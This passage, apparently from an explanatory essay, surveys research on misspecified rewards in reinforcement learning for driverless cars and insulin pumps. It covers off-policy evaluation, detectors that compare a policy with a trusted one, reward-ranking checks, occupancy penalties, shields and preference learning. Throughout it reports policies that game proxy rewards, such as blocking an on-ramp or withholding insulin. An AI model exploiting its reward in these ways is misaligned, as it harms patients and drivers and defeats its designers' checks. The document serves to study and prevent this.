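Crash data can therefore show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver, at least on city streets. But it tests the whole vehicle, including the sensors, the maps and any fixed safety rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Good safety rules can prevent the crashes a bad reward would cause, and a car trained on a good reward may still crash because a sensor failed. Crash counts would also miss the policy that blocked the ramp, because it can delay the stranded drivers without causing a collision.

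The evidence also comes late. Waymo calls it retrospective and uses separate methods to decide whether its cars are ready for the road. A designer choosing between two rewards has no such evidence for either.

Some outcomes are too rare to test even with a large fleet. An earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles, and its researchers chose their three crash outcomes partly because that distance was enough to test them statistically. Driving 271 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 90 million miles.

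Engineers can get evidence sooner by counting more common events that usually precede a disaster, such as hard braking or mildly low blood sugar. But a policy can change how well these events predict harm. For example, an engineer who counted only hard braking might have judged Uber's test car in Tempe safer with its one-second braking delay than without it.

### Learning from old patient records

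Doctors have already treated thousands of patients and recorded what happened, and researchers can try to judge a new policy from those records. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because the data come from a different policy, in this case the doctors' own decisions.

The most direct method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The estimated return of the new policy π from n records is

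V(π) = (1/n) × (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ)

Each record has a return G and a weight w. To get w, we compute the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) for every decision in the record and multiply the ratios together. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that a doctor would.

Suppose the new policy recommends one dose at each decision, and doctors choose that dose 70 per cent of the time. Any patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once gets zero weight. Over 20 decisions, a share of 0.7²⁰, or about 8 in 10,000 records, matches the policy throughout. Each of those eight patients then counts as about 1,250 patients. If one of them dies for an unrelated reason, the policy's estimated death rate rises by more than 12 percentage points.

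The matching patients may also be unusual. Suppose doctors agree with the policy on 90 per cent of decisions for mild cases but only 50 per cent for severe ones. Among 10,000 patients of each kind, about 1,200 mild cases would match over 20 decisions, and most likely no severe ones. In theory the weights correct for this imbalance, but they cannot do so when the severe cases are missing entirely. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about the patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagree most.

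Insulin pumps make the problem worse because they dose so often. Even if a new policy agreed with the old controller 99 per cent of the time, only about 1 record in 18 would match the new policy for a full day of 288 doses, and practically none would match for twenty days.

An evaluator can use more of the data by training a model on the records to predict what would follow each treatment, then using the model to estimate the policy's return. These estimates are steadier, but they may be wrong for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the model with importance sampling, and is correct on average if either the model or the estimate of the doctors' behaviour is right. None of these methods can correct for something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the records, such as how ill the patient looked.

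Off-policy evaluation estimates G, which in many studies is the return under the same formula that trained the policy. This further limitation matters most for checking a reward, because a high estimate then shows only that the policy scores well under that formula, as in the study of heart-surgery patients. Estimating survival instead, as several sepsis studies try to do, is a better test, but the evaluator must again decide which outcome to count.

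Medicine has a well-established way to test a dosing policy on people, which is to begin with small, closely supervised trials. In the five-day hospital trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors reviewed every recommendation. But supervision protects patients by stopping the doses that would reveal a fault, so such a trial tests the policy and the doctors together. A designer also cannot run a new trial each time a weight in the reward changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that comparing rewards requires examples of both good and bad behaviour, and that collecting the bad ones would often be unsafe.

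### Simulators that share their designers' blind spots

A controller can behave badly any number of times in a simulator without hurting anyone. The simulator is a good check on a reward as long as it includes the situations that the reward handles badly.

Suppose the people who write a reward overlook one hazard in ten, and the people who build the simulator also overlook one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one hazard in a hundred is missed by both. If both groups assume that patients eat and take insulin but never exercise, they overlook the same hazards, and one in ten is missed by both. The Interstate 24 simulation, which had no on-ramp, had this problem to some extent.

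The FDA accepted the original version of the insulin simulator as a substitute for animal trials of some insulin treatments, which is a good reason to trust it for patients under ordinary control. But a learned policy may push the simulated patient outside those conditions. In *Correlated Proxies*, the policy trained to save money kept glucose risk so high for so long that the simulation no longer matched anything that happens to people.

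Simulators have exposed most of the known failures in both tasks, including the blocked ramp. Researchers found each one by watching the policy or scoring it with a second formula. If Pan and colleagues had recorded only average speed, they would have seen steady improvement as the networks grew.

### When a good correlation breaks down

A designer can also check a proxy by measuring how closely it follows the true reward in ordinary driving or treatment, but training changes which situations occur, so the measurement may not hold afterward.

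Suppose the proxy and the true reward are equal on nearly every step under the base policy, with half the steps worth 1 and half worth −1. One step in a million leads to a strange state where the proxy is 10 and the true reward is −100. The correlation between the two rewards over all steps is still 0.994. A designer who checked 100,000 steps, almost a year of readings from one glucose monitor, would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the strange state. But a policy that learned to stay there would earn ten times as much proxy reward as the best ordinary behaviour, while its true reward would be −100 at every step.

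Pan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Except for average speed at the merge, the correlation fell during training but mostly stayed high.

Their finding counts against the check, because the true reward fell in some of the cases where the correlation stayed positive. They calculated each correlation over the runs of a single policy. Both rewards could, for example, be higher in light traffic and lower in heavy traffic, even if the policy drove badly in every run. A correlation within one policy's runs therefore cannot show whether that policy is better than the one before it.

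### Detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect a bad policy without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller network that behaves acceptably. At every tenth step while the unknown policy drives, the detector calculates the trusted policy's action probabilities for the same situation. It measures how far these are from the unknown policy's probabilities, using either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The average or the range of these distances over the run is the policy's abnormality score.

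The researchers judged the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Policies trained on | Average Jensen-Shannon (%) | Average Hellinger (%) | Range of Hellinger (%) |
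|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted reward, merge | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Speed only near the merge | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Average speed, merge | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Misweighted reward, bottleneck | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic reward without political cost | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. For the policies that could learn to block the ramp, the two detectors based on averages were little better than chance. A designer who does not know what kind of fault to expect cannot tell which detector to use.

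The numbers are also imprecise because they come from few policies. The first row compares 7 problematic policies with 3 acceptable ones, which makes only 21 pairs. For that row, Pan and colleagues report a best F-1 score of 0.824 for all three detectors. F-1 combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score.

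The detectors were not tested on insulin dosing, where comparing single actions may work especially badly. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example of a policy that doses slightly less than the base policy at each step. The small differences add up, and the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. A detector that measured only doses could miss this, while one that measured glucose would probably detect it.

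A detector that compares a policy with a trusted one measures how much their behaviour differs, not whether the difference is harmful. It would also flag a policy that drove much better than the trusted one, so someone still has to examine each alarm and decide whether the new behaviour is good.

### Comparing rankings before training

Another tool tests the reward function itself, before anyone trains a policy on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks several example runs, the reward function ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

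coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a car has four options. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, but they agree with the reward on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

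If the designer changes the return for a crash to −100, the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But the reward may still be far too lenient, because a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a crash would be worth 8.9, well above staying parked. The coefficient does not reflect this unless that gamble is among the options.

The coefficient also weights all disagreements equally. Suppose another reward gives −1 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks staying parked above a safe trip but otherwise matches people's preferences, so it also scores 0.67. A car that maximized this reward would stay parked, while one that maximized the earlier reward would keep driving even if it crashed on every tenth trip.

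Despite these limits, the tool takes little effort to use and catches simple mistakes. The parked-car check by Knox and colleagues is much the same test with a single pair. A designer can also add harmless hints through potential-based shaping without changing the coefficient, provided that all the runs start from the same state or the same mix of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work on or study reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid world. They picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. They also rated the choice as easier with the coefficients. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own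 measure, the time the agent spent without hunger, and driving has no agreed score of this kind.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a real person's judgements and a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had provided the preferences by judging 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent if not.

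The improvement is large but uncertain. The second figure and its reported spread imply that, of the five people without the coefficient, one wrote a reward that nearly always worked and four wrote rewards that nearly always failed. The coefficient also saved little work, as participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

Both studies depend on someone who can tell a good run from a bad one. This is easy with a lunar lander, which either reaches the pad or doesn't. A doctor comparing two twenty-day glucose records would have to weigh 5,760 readings in each, and two doctors might disagree for good reasons. The doctor also needs bad runs to compare, and these usually have to come from a simulator for safety.

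Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the coefficient to the insulin and highway tasks because training a policy for every candidate reward would have taken too much computation. They used 500 runs for each comparison. Ranking them would take more than 3,700 human judgements even with an efficient sorting method, so they used a "ground-truth" formula instead. The runs came from policies being trained on that same formula, so they may contain few examples of the exploits that a different reward would encourage.

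Even a reward with a perfect score can lead to bad behavior. The researchers gave a language model a detailed description of the average-speed formula and asked it to write a reward for the highway. Its reward had a coefficient of 1.00, meaning that it ranked the runs the same way as the average-speed formula, but a policy trained on either could still learn to block the ramp.

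## Limiting the policy instead of perfecting the reward

A designer who can't be sure that a reward is sound can assume it is flawed and restrict the policy. One way is to keep the policy close to a base policy that people already accept, such as ordinary human driving. Another is to set limits outside the reward, such as a rule that blocks any lane change into a gap that is too small.

### How far a policy can safely move

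*Correlated Proxies* supports staying close with a theorem. It applies to any proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and it sets a minimum on how much true reward a new policy gains:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proxy gain is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The true gain is the same quantity for the true reward, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The remaining term, χ² (the chi-squared divergence), measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

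χ² = E_new[ μ_new(s,a) / μ_base(s,a) − 1 ]

Here μ(s,a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, and E_new is the average over the new policy's own visits. If the policies behave identically, every ratio is 1 and χ² is 0. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up half of the base policy's time, and divides its time among them in the same proportions, each ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If those situations take up a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4.

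With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain at χ² = 1 is (1 − 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0.5, where 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²). At χ² = 4 it is (1 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = −0.25. The proxy gain is the same, but the policy has moved so far that the true reward may be lower than under the base policy.

The proof treats the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error, with both rewards scaled to the same units. Under the base policy, the error averages zero and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can gain from the error only by spending more time where the error is positive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

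The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so at χ² = 1 the best possible guarantee for a correlation of 0.8 is 0.5. Weak correlations guarantee very little. At r = 0.3, the guarantee is above zero only if the policy achieves more than 95 per cent of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the base policy.

The theorem gives an accurate bound for the strange state from the earlier example, which occurs once in a million steps and has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −100. A policy that stays there has a χ² of about a million. Its proxy gain is 10, but with a correlation of 0.994 the error term is about 109, so the theorem allows for a loss of about 100 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the loss that occurs. But a designer whose data never included that state would estimate a correlation of exactly 1 and apply no penalty.

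### Turning the theorem into a training method

ORPO, short for occupancy-regularized policy optimization, trains a policy to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

A copy of the base policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a policy that actually maximises this expression cannot earn less true reward than the base policy, but it may not earn more. *Correlated Proxies* constructs examples in which a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

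Nobody can directly calculate how often a neural network policy will visit each situation in a complex task. ORPO therefore estimates the ratio μ_new/μ_base with a second network, a discriminator that learns to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or the base policy. If the new policy visits a pair 20 times as often as the base policy, ORPO subtracts a penalty 20 times as large as it would for a pair that both visit equally often. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the discriminator, because the ratios change whenever the policy does.

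The χ² penalty is harsher on unusual behaviour than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers commonly use when they train language models. If the new policy visits a state–action pair 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the χ² penalty is about 1,000, but the KL penalty is only about 7 because it grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

### Slightly less insulin, 288 times a day

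The usual language-model penalty also differs in that it compares the probability of each action in a given state. This action matching is easier to calculate, and the choice makes no difference when a task consists of a single decision, but a glucose run has 5,760 decisions.

Suppose each dose a policy gives is 0.01 units smaller than the base controller's, and the patient's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. Each shortfall leaves glucose 0.5 mg/dL higher. Over a day the shortfalls add up to 2.9 units, enough to leave glucose 144 mg/dL higher if nothing corrected it. The controller gives more insulin as glucose rises, so a policy that imitated it closely would correct some of this rise. Glucose would still settle at a higher level, though, and could stay there for days. A penalty that compares occupancy measures can detect this change because it includes the glucose readings.

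*Correlated Proxies* proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true gain. It also compares the penalties in simulation. The table shows median true returns over five training runs, in thousands, where closer to zero is better:

| Policy | Glucose | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Matching actions, KL | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Matching actions, χ² | −74.8 | −1.29 |
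| Matching states, χ² | −54.7 | −2.18 |
| Matching states and actions, χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

All of these results are far better than the −599.0 and −57.38 that the same proxies produced with no limit on the policy. In the glucose task, action matching prevented the disastrous result but did no better than the base policy. Matching both states and actions achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward.

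Action matching did nearly as well as occupancy matching in traffic, probably because blocking a ramp requires actions that human drivers almost never choose. A penalty on actions is therefore enough to discourage it. The 300-step runs also leave less time for small differences to build up.

At least one run failed in a way the medians don't show. When the researchers matched only states in traffic and used the KL penalty, the median was a respectable −1.34, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6. A single run that blocked the ramp about as badly as an unrestricted policy would produce roughly that spread.

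These are also best-case figures. For each method, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the result with the highest true reward. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out, a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the penalty strength this way.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

That paper proposes a max-min method, which considers every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. An opponent in effect picks the true reward after seeing the policy. The worst case has an exact formula, in the same units as before:

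worst-case true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the formula gives a guarantee of 0.8 at χ² = 1 and −0.24 at χ² = 4, compared with 0.5 and −0.25 from the earlier theorem. The guarantee is better because the formula penalises only the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain doesn't account for. At χ² = 1, the policy has moved only as far as its proxy gain requires, so the penalty is zero.

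In simulation, the new max-min method did not clearly beat ORPO on the true reward. Glucose scores, in thousands, were −79.7 for the base policy, −49.7 for ORPO and −48.2 for max-min. Traffic scores, which are not comparable with those in the table above, were −1,004 for the base policy, −666 for ORPO and −750 for max-min.

Max-min, which optimises for the worst case, did much better there than ORPO. On a scale where the base policy scores zero, the worst-case glucose score was −1.7 for max-min and −27.5 for ORPO, and the worst-case traffic scores were −268 and about −19,600. All of these scores are below zero, so neither method guaranteed that its trained policies would improve on the base policy at the assumed correlation. The evidence that they did improve comes from checking them against a known true reward, which is possible only in an experiment.

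Both methods need an estimate of the correlation, and max-min is very sensitive to it. These are its true returns at different assumed correlations:

| Assumed correlation | Glucose, thousands (base −79.7) | Traffic (base −1,004) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −169.3 | −1,428 |
| 0.3 | −118.3 | −750 |
| 0.4 | −113.5 | −733 |
| 0.5 | −125.1 | −1,034 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | −1,399 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 | −1,359 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | −1,337 |

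Of the nine correlation values tested, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat the base policy in traffic, and only 0.7 and above did so for glucose. The poor results at low values are surprising because a lower assumed correlation should make a policy more cautious, and the most cautious policy would simply copy the base policy, scoring −79.7 in traffic or −1,004 for glucose. Excessive caution, the researchers' explanation, therefore can't explain scores far below the base policy's. It seems more likely that training failed to maximise the formula, or that the discriminator misjudged the ratios.

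The researchers chose a correlation without using the true reward by taking the value with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Both choices beat the base policy. However, assuming a higher correlation usually makes the worst case milder by definition, so this rule may favour optimistic assumptions.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, so the opponent can change only the weights. In traffic, using speed, acceleration and the gap to the next car, the worst-case score rose to 0.20, a guaranteed improvement. When the researchers replaced speed with travel time, which the proxy lacked, the worst-case score fell to −0.12. The guarantee therefore covered wrong weights but not the ontological error that caused the blocked ramp. The researchers did not try this variant on glucose, partly because they lacked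 the medical knowledge to choose the quantities.

### Where the base policy has never been

If the base policy never visits a situation, the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. In theory both methods rule out such situations, because the ratio μ_new/μ_base becomes infinite. In practice the discriminator only estimates the ratio. In traffic, the ORPO policy spent about 4 steps in 10,000 in such situations, and the theorem doesn't apply to a policy that does this. The max-min policy, whose discriminator was trained more thoroughly, spent none. For glucose, the discriminator detected no such situations under any policy, but the researchers suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

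A patient can also end up in an unfamiliar state even when the policy makes no mistake, for instance by exercising after a large dose. Keeping the new policy close to the base policy discourages actions that lead to severe lows but provides little guidance on how to treat them.

The base policy also has to be good enough to be worth staying near. If it is close to the best possible policy, the theorem implies that the new policy is too. But doing at least as well as an overly cautious insulin controller is a low standard. The penalty also discourages any improvement that requires behaviour the base policy never shows.

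### A budget for lows

Limits outside the reward don't need a base policy. In *constrained learning*, the designer separates harm from the reward, counts it as a cost and sets a budget:

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

For insulin, the reward could be 1 point for each reading in range, and the cost could be 1 point for each reading below 54 mg/dL. The consensus target is to keep less than 1 per cent of readings below that level, which gives a budget d of about 3 a day.

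The most common training method, called the Lagrangian method, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The designer chooses the limit on the cost, and training raises λ when the policy exceeds that limit and lowers it when the policy is under it. For example, λ goes up if the policy causes six very low readings a day and down if it causes one. Suppose the policy could gain ten readings in range by accepting three more very low ones. That trade would increase the reward after the penalty only if λ were below about 3.3.

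This kind of limit applies to an average, so it still allows an occasional long episode of low blood sugar. The policy can also exceed the limit early in training, before λ has risen far enough.

A trained policy may exceed its cost limit even when the designer has stated that limit correctly. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight constrained methods on a simulated robot that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The usual cost limit for this benchmark is 25 per run. An unconstrained policy had an average cost of 110 and a reward of 11.4. Only one constrained method stayed under 25, and its reward was negative. Four of the eight had a higher cost than the unconstrained policy. The comparison is rough because the results varied widely between runs and two methods have identical figures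 to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

### Blocking a dose

A shield acts on individual decisions instead, and replaces any action that breaks a rule, whatever reward it would earn.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 95 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. At that rate, it will be 65 in half an hour. A shield that suspends insulin whenever the half-hour forecast is below 70 would change the policy's dose to zero. But the insulin already in the body would keep lowering glucose, so this rule can act too late. To intervene earlier, a shield has to predict the effect of each dose before the pump delivers it.

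Liu and colleagues built a shield of this kind for simulated patients. Every three minutes, a network estimates the near-term risk of each possible dose on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller discards doses with a risk above 0.25 and picks the remaining dose with the highest estimated value. If every dose is too risky, it gives the least risky one. Five networks estimate each dose's value, and the controller gives the lowest estimate more weight as the risk rises. If the highest estimate is 10, the lowest is 4 and the risk is 0.2, the controller uses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

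The table compares this controller with an ordinary learned policy and a conventional PID controller over 14 simulated days:

| Patients and controller | In range (%) | Below 70 (%) | Above 180 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Adults, learned policy | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 |
| Adults, with risk shield | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| Adolescents, PID | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Adolescents, learned policy | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
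| Adolescents, with risk shield | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

The shielded controller had the most time in range in both groups. But adults spent almost twice as long with glucose below 70 mg/dL as under the ordinary learned policy, which is a poor result for a device meant to prevent dangerous doses. Liu and colleagues rate their controller best overall by averaging its ranks for time in range, time low and time high, which counts lows and highs as equally bad.

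The estimated risk fell on the same side of the 0.25 threshold as the risk calculated afterwards 98 per cent of the time. Both calculations used the same formula, the first with the predicted glucose change and the second with the actual change, so their agreement cannot show whether the formula measures clinical danger. The estimated risk was above the threshold at nearly half of all steps. If that figure refers to the doses given, the controller often had no acceptable dose and chose the least risky one.

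### Refusing a lane change

A driving shield can use the physics of braking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculate the gap a car needs to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. With their settings, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs up to 1.25 metres to react and 8.3 metres to brake, or 9.6 metres in all if the obstacle ahead is stationary.

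The shield checks four gaps: those to the cars ahead and behind in the current lane, and those to the cars ahead and behind in the neighbouring lane. A 16-row table lists the permitted actions for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps. The shield permits a lane change only if both gaps in the neighbouring lane are safe. If the shield blocks the policy's first choice, the car uses another network trained without that action.

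Yan and colleagues compared this method with a policy that had no limit and with a constrained policy of the Lagrange type. In some tests, other cars forced their way into the car's lane. The table shows the percentage of simulated test runs without a collision:

| Task | No limit | Cost constraint | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 100 |
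| Two lanes, cars cutting in | 5.0 | 37.9 | 92.9 |
| Merging, cars cutting in | 62.0 | 48.7 | 95.4 |
| Exiting, cars cutting in | 27.5 | 64.2 | 92.7 |

The shielded policy also had a different reward, but that explains little of the difference. In the two-lane task with cars cutting in, removing the special reward lowered the collision-free share from 92.9 to 87.1 per cent, while removing the set of networks that applies the shield lowered it to 38.8 per cent. The shield also prevented collisions during training, which a better reward could not have done. In the ordinary two-lane task, the policy with no limit crashed in essentially every training run, while the shielded policy never crashed.

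A shield controls only its own car, so it can't stop another driver from cutting in. On a road with more lanes, 13.4 per cent of runs with such drivers ended in a collision. The conditions were otherwise easy, since the simulator supplied exact positions and the car's top speed was 36 km/h. At 108 km/h, the same formula requires 79 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle, but the simulated car could detect one only within 50 metres.

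### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks limits by priority instead of weighting them. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and its rules are to avoid collisions, then to keep a safe gap, then to make progress. Changing lanes now would save 20 seconds but leave the gap two metres too short. Neither changing lanes nor waiting causes a collision, so the car chooses by the second rule and waits, which keeps the gap safe. With weights, the car would change lanes if 20 seconds were worth more than two metres, but with ranked rules no amount of time saved can make up for the unsafe gap.

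Strict ranking is awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Any trip carries some chance of a collision and a parked car carries almost none, so a car that always put avoiding collisions first would stay parked. A pump that put avoiding low blood sugar above everything else would give no insulin. The designer has to decide how small a risk counts as obeying the rule, and that threshold sets a trade-off between safety and other goals, much as a weight would.

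Written rules often still end up with weights. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) wrote rules for a simulated highway in a formal language that can describe events over time, such as "a car has been too close ahead for ten steps". The goals were to avoid collisions, go fast and prefer the right-hand lanes. Because these goals conflict, the researchers attached rewards and penalties to the rules and tuned them. The rules make the reward easier to read, but someone still has to decide how much speed to give up to stay in a preferred lane. The researchers leave for future work a shield that would forbid accelerating when a car is too close.

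### Do limits only move the problem?

*Correlated Proxies* objects that constrained learning just shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The insulin shield supports this objection. Its risk formula is another proxy, and the controller followed it closely while adults spent more time with low blood glucose.

The highway shield also supports this point. A simpler version that picked the policy's next-best safe action avoided collisions in only 38.0 per cent of two-lane runs with cars cutting in. Adding rules for interpreting the traffic raised this to 87.5 per cent. The rule "keep a safe gap" is incomplete without a way to decide which lane a car is in, so one of the added rules counts a car near the lane marking as a hazard in both lanes.

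Limits can also miss the failure entirely. A shield that suspends insulin when glucose is low would not have helped the simulated patients whose policy withheld insulin to save money, because their glucose was far too high. A safe-gap rule would let a car wait on the on-ramp forever. In both cases, a typical safety rule treats the harmful action as safe. A designer could set a maximum glucose level or waiting time, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

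The reply is that a few limits may be easier to state and verify than a full set of weights, which is convincing for immediate physical dangers. An engineer can check the braking formula by hand and go through all 16 rows of the table without training anything. They would find, for example, that when all four gaps are unsafe, the table permits only holding the current speed, which may also be unsafe. The table also stays the same when someone changes the reward and retrains the policy, whereas the effect of a new weight is unknown until training ends. Doctors have already agreed on limits for time spent with low blood sugar, but not on how many high readings are as bad as one low reading.

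The reply is weaker for slow or indirect harm, such as years of high glucose or a few stranded drivers, because no single action is clearly wrong. Staying near a base policy is more useful there because it can discourage failures the designer didn't anticipate. Occupancy matching, for example, discourages the car from blocking the ramp. A designer could use both, with a shield to block the unsafe lane change and a base policy to keep the car from waiting on the ramp.

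## Learning and repairing rewards from human judgements

A shield, or a penalty for leaving the base policy, limits the harm a bad reward can do but doesn't improve the reward. Researchers can also try to improve it by asking people to judge what a policy does. A doctor who cannot write a formula for good dosing may still be able to pick the better of two glucose records.

### Turning choices into a reward

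In *preference learning*, a person compares pairs of trajectories, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain the choices. Developers of language models know the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The program usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

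R is the return under the candidate reward function. If drive A has a return of 7 and drive B a return of 5, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 5 points gives 0.99.

The candidate reward is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model gave drive B a probability of 0.12 but the person chose it, training raises the return of B, lowers that of A, or does both. A policy then trains on the new reward, and in most versions the person then judges the new policy's behaviour.

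Human choices between runs of equal length provide no information about a constant added to the reward at every step. If runs can end early, that constant can determine whether dying early scores higher than surviving.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers the reward from what experts do rather than from comparisons they make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes how Asoh and colleagues applied this in 2013 to diabetes prescriptions from the University of Tokyo Hospital. They sorted patients' diabetes into normal, medium and severe, and inferred rewards of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The medium level probably got the highest reward because many patients stayed there despite treatment and the method treated this common result as the doctors' goal. Doctors who compare records can prefer one showing a result that few real patients achieve.

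Comparisons can also produce the wrong reward, because researchers often show people short clips to save effort, and the formula counts only the reward inside each clip. Suppose a clip covers the hour after dinner, and glucose stays near 140 mg/dL because of a dose large enough to cause a severe low at midnight. A doctor who notices the dose will reject the clip, and the program may learn to assign a low reward to readings near 140.

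People also judge an action by what they expect to happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but may be fatal if it doesn't. A judge who overrates the car may choose the cliff road, and a mediocre policy trained on that choice could drive off the edge. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' choices by changing their beliefs about what the car could do.

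### Judging twenty days of dosing

When a person chooses between two twenty-day glucose runs, they give one judgement on thousands of insulin doses. If the run they prefer includes one bad night, their choice does not show which doses caused it.

The number of choices is also a problem. In one glucose experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cut each twenty-day run into three parts of almost a week to save computer memory. In each round they compared each of 39 parts from one policy with each of 39 from another, making 1,521 choices. A doctor taking two minutes per choice would need about 51 hours. A perfectly consistent doctor could rank the same 78 parts with about 380 choices, in about 13 hours, but the next round brings a new policy and new parts to rank. Tan and colleagues, who trained their sepsis reward on discharge summaries, note that explicit choices are costly and hard to collect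 at scale in clinics.

In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) argue that pairwise choices are poorly suited to insulin dosing and propose that patients draw their ratings instead. A patient sketches a line beneath their own past record, ranging from +1 where the dosing matched their goal to −1 where it went against it. This lets them mark a bad night directly. A network learns to predict the line and then scores the rest of the patient's data. Two days of labelled readings were enough for competitive results.

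In simulation, this method produced a lower total glucose risk than a conventional PID controller at six of seven target settings, and about 9 per cent less risk on average. However, the simulation used only three virtual patients, and the researchers generated the sketches with preset formulas. The safeguard keeps each dose close to that of a policy trained on the Magni risk, with a slider to adjust how close, so it shares the weakness of action matching.

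### Repairing a reward that someone has already written

Learning a reward from nothing wastes what the designer already knows. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the human-written proxy and learn only a correction, g:

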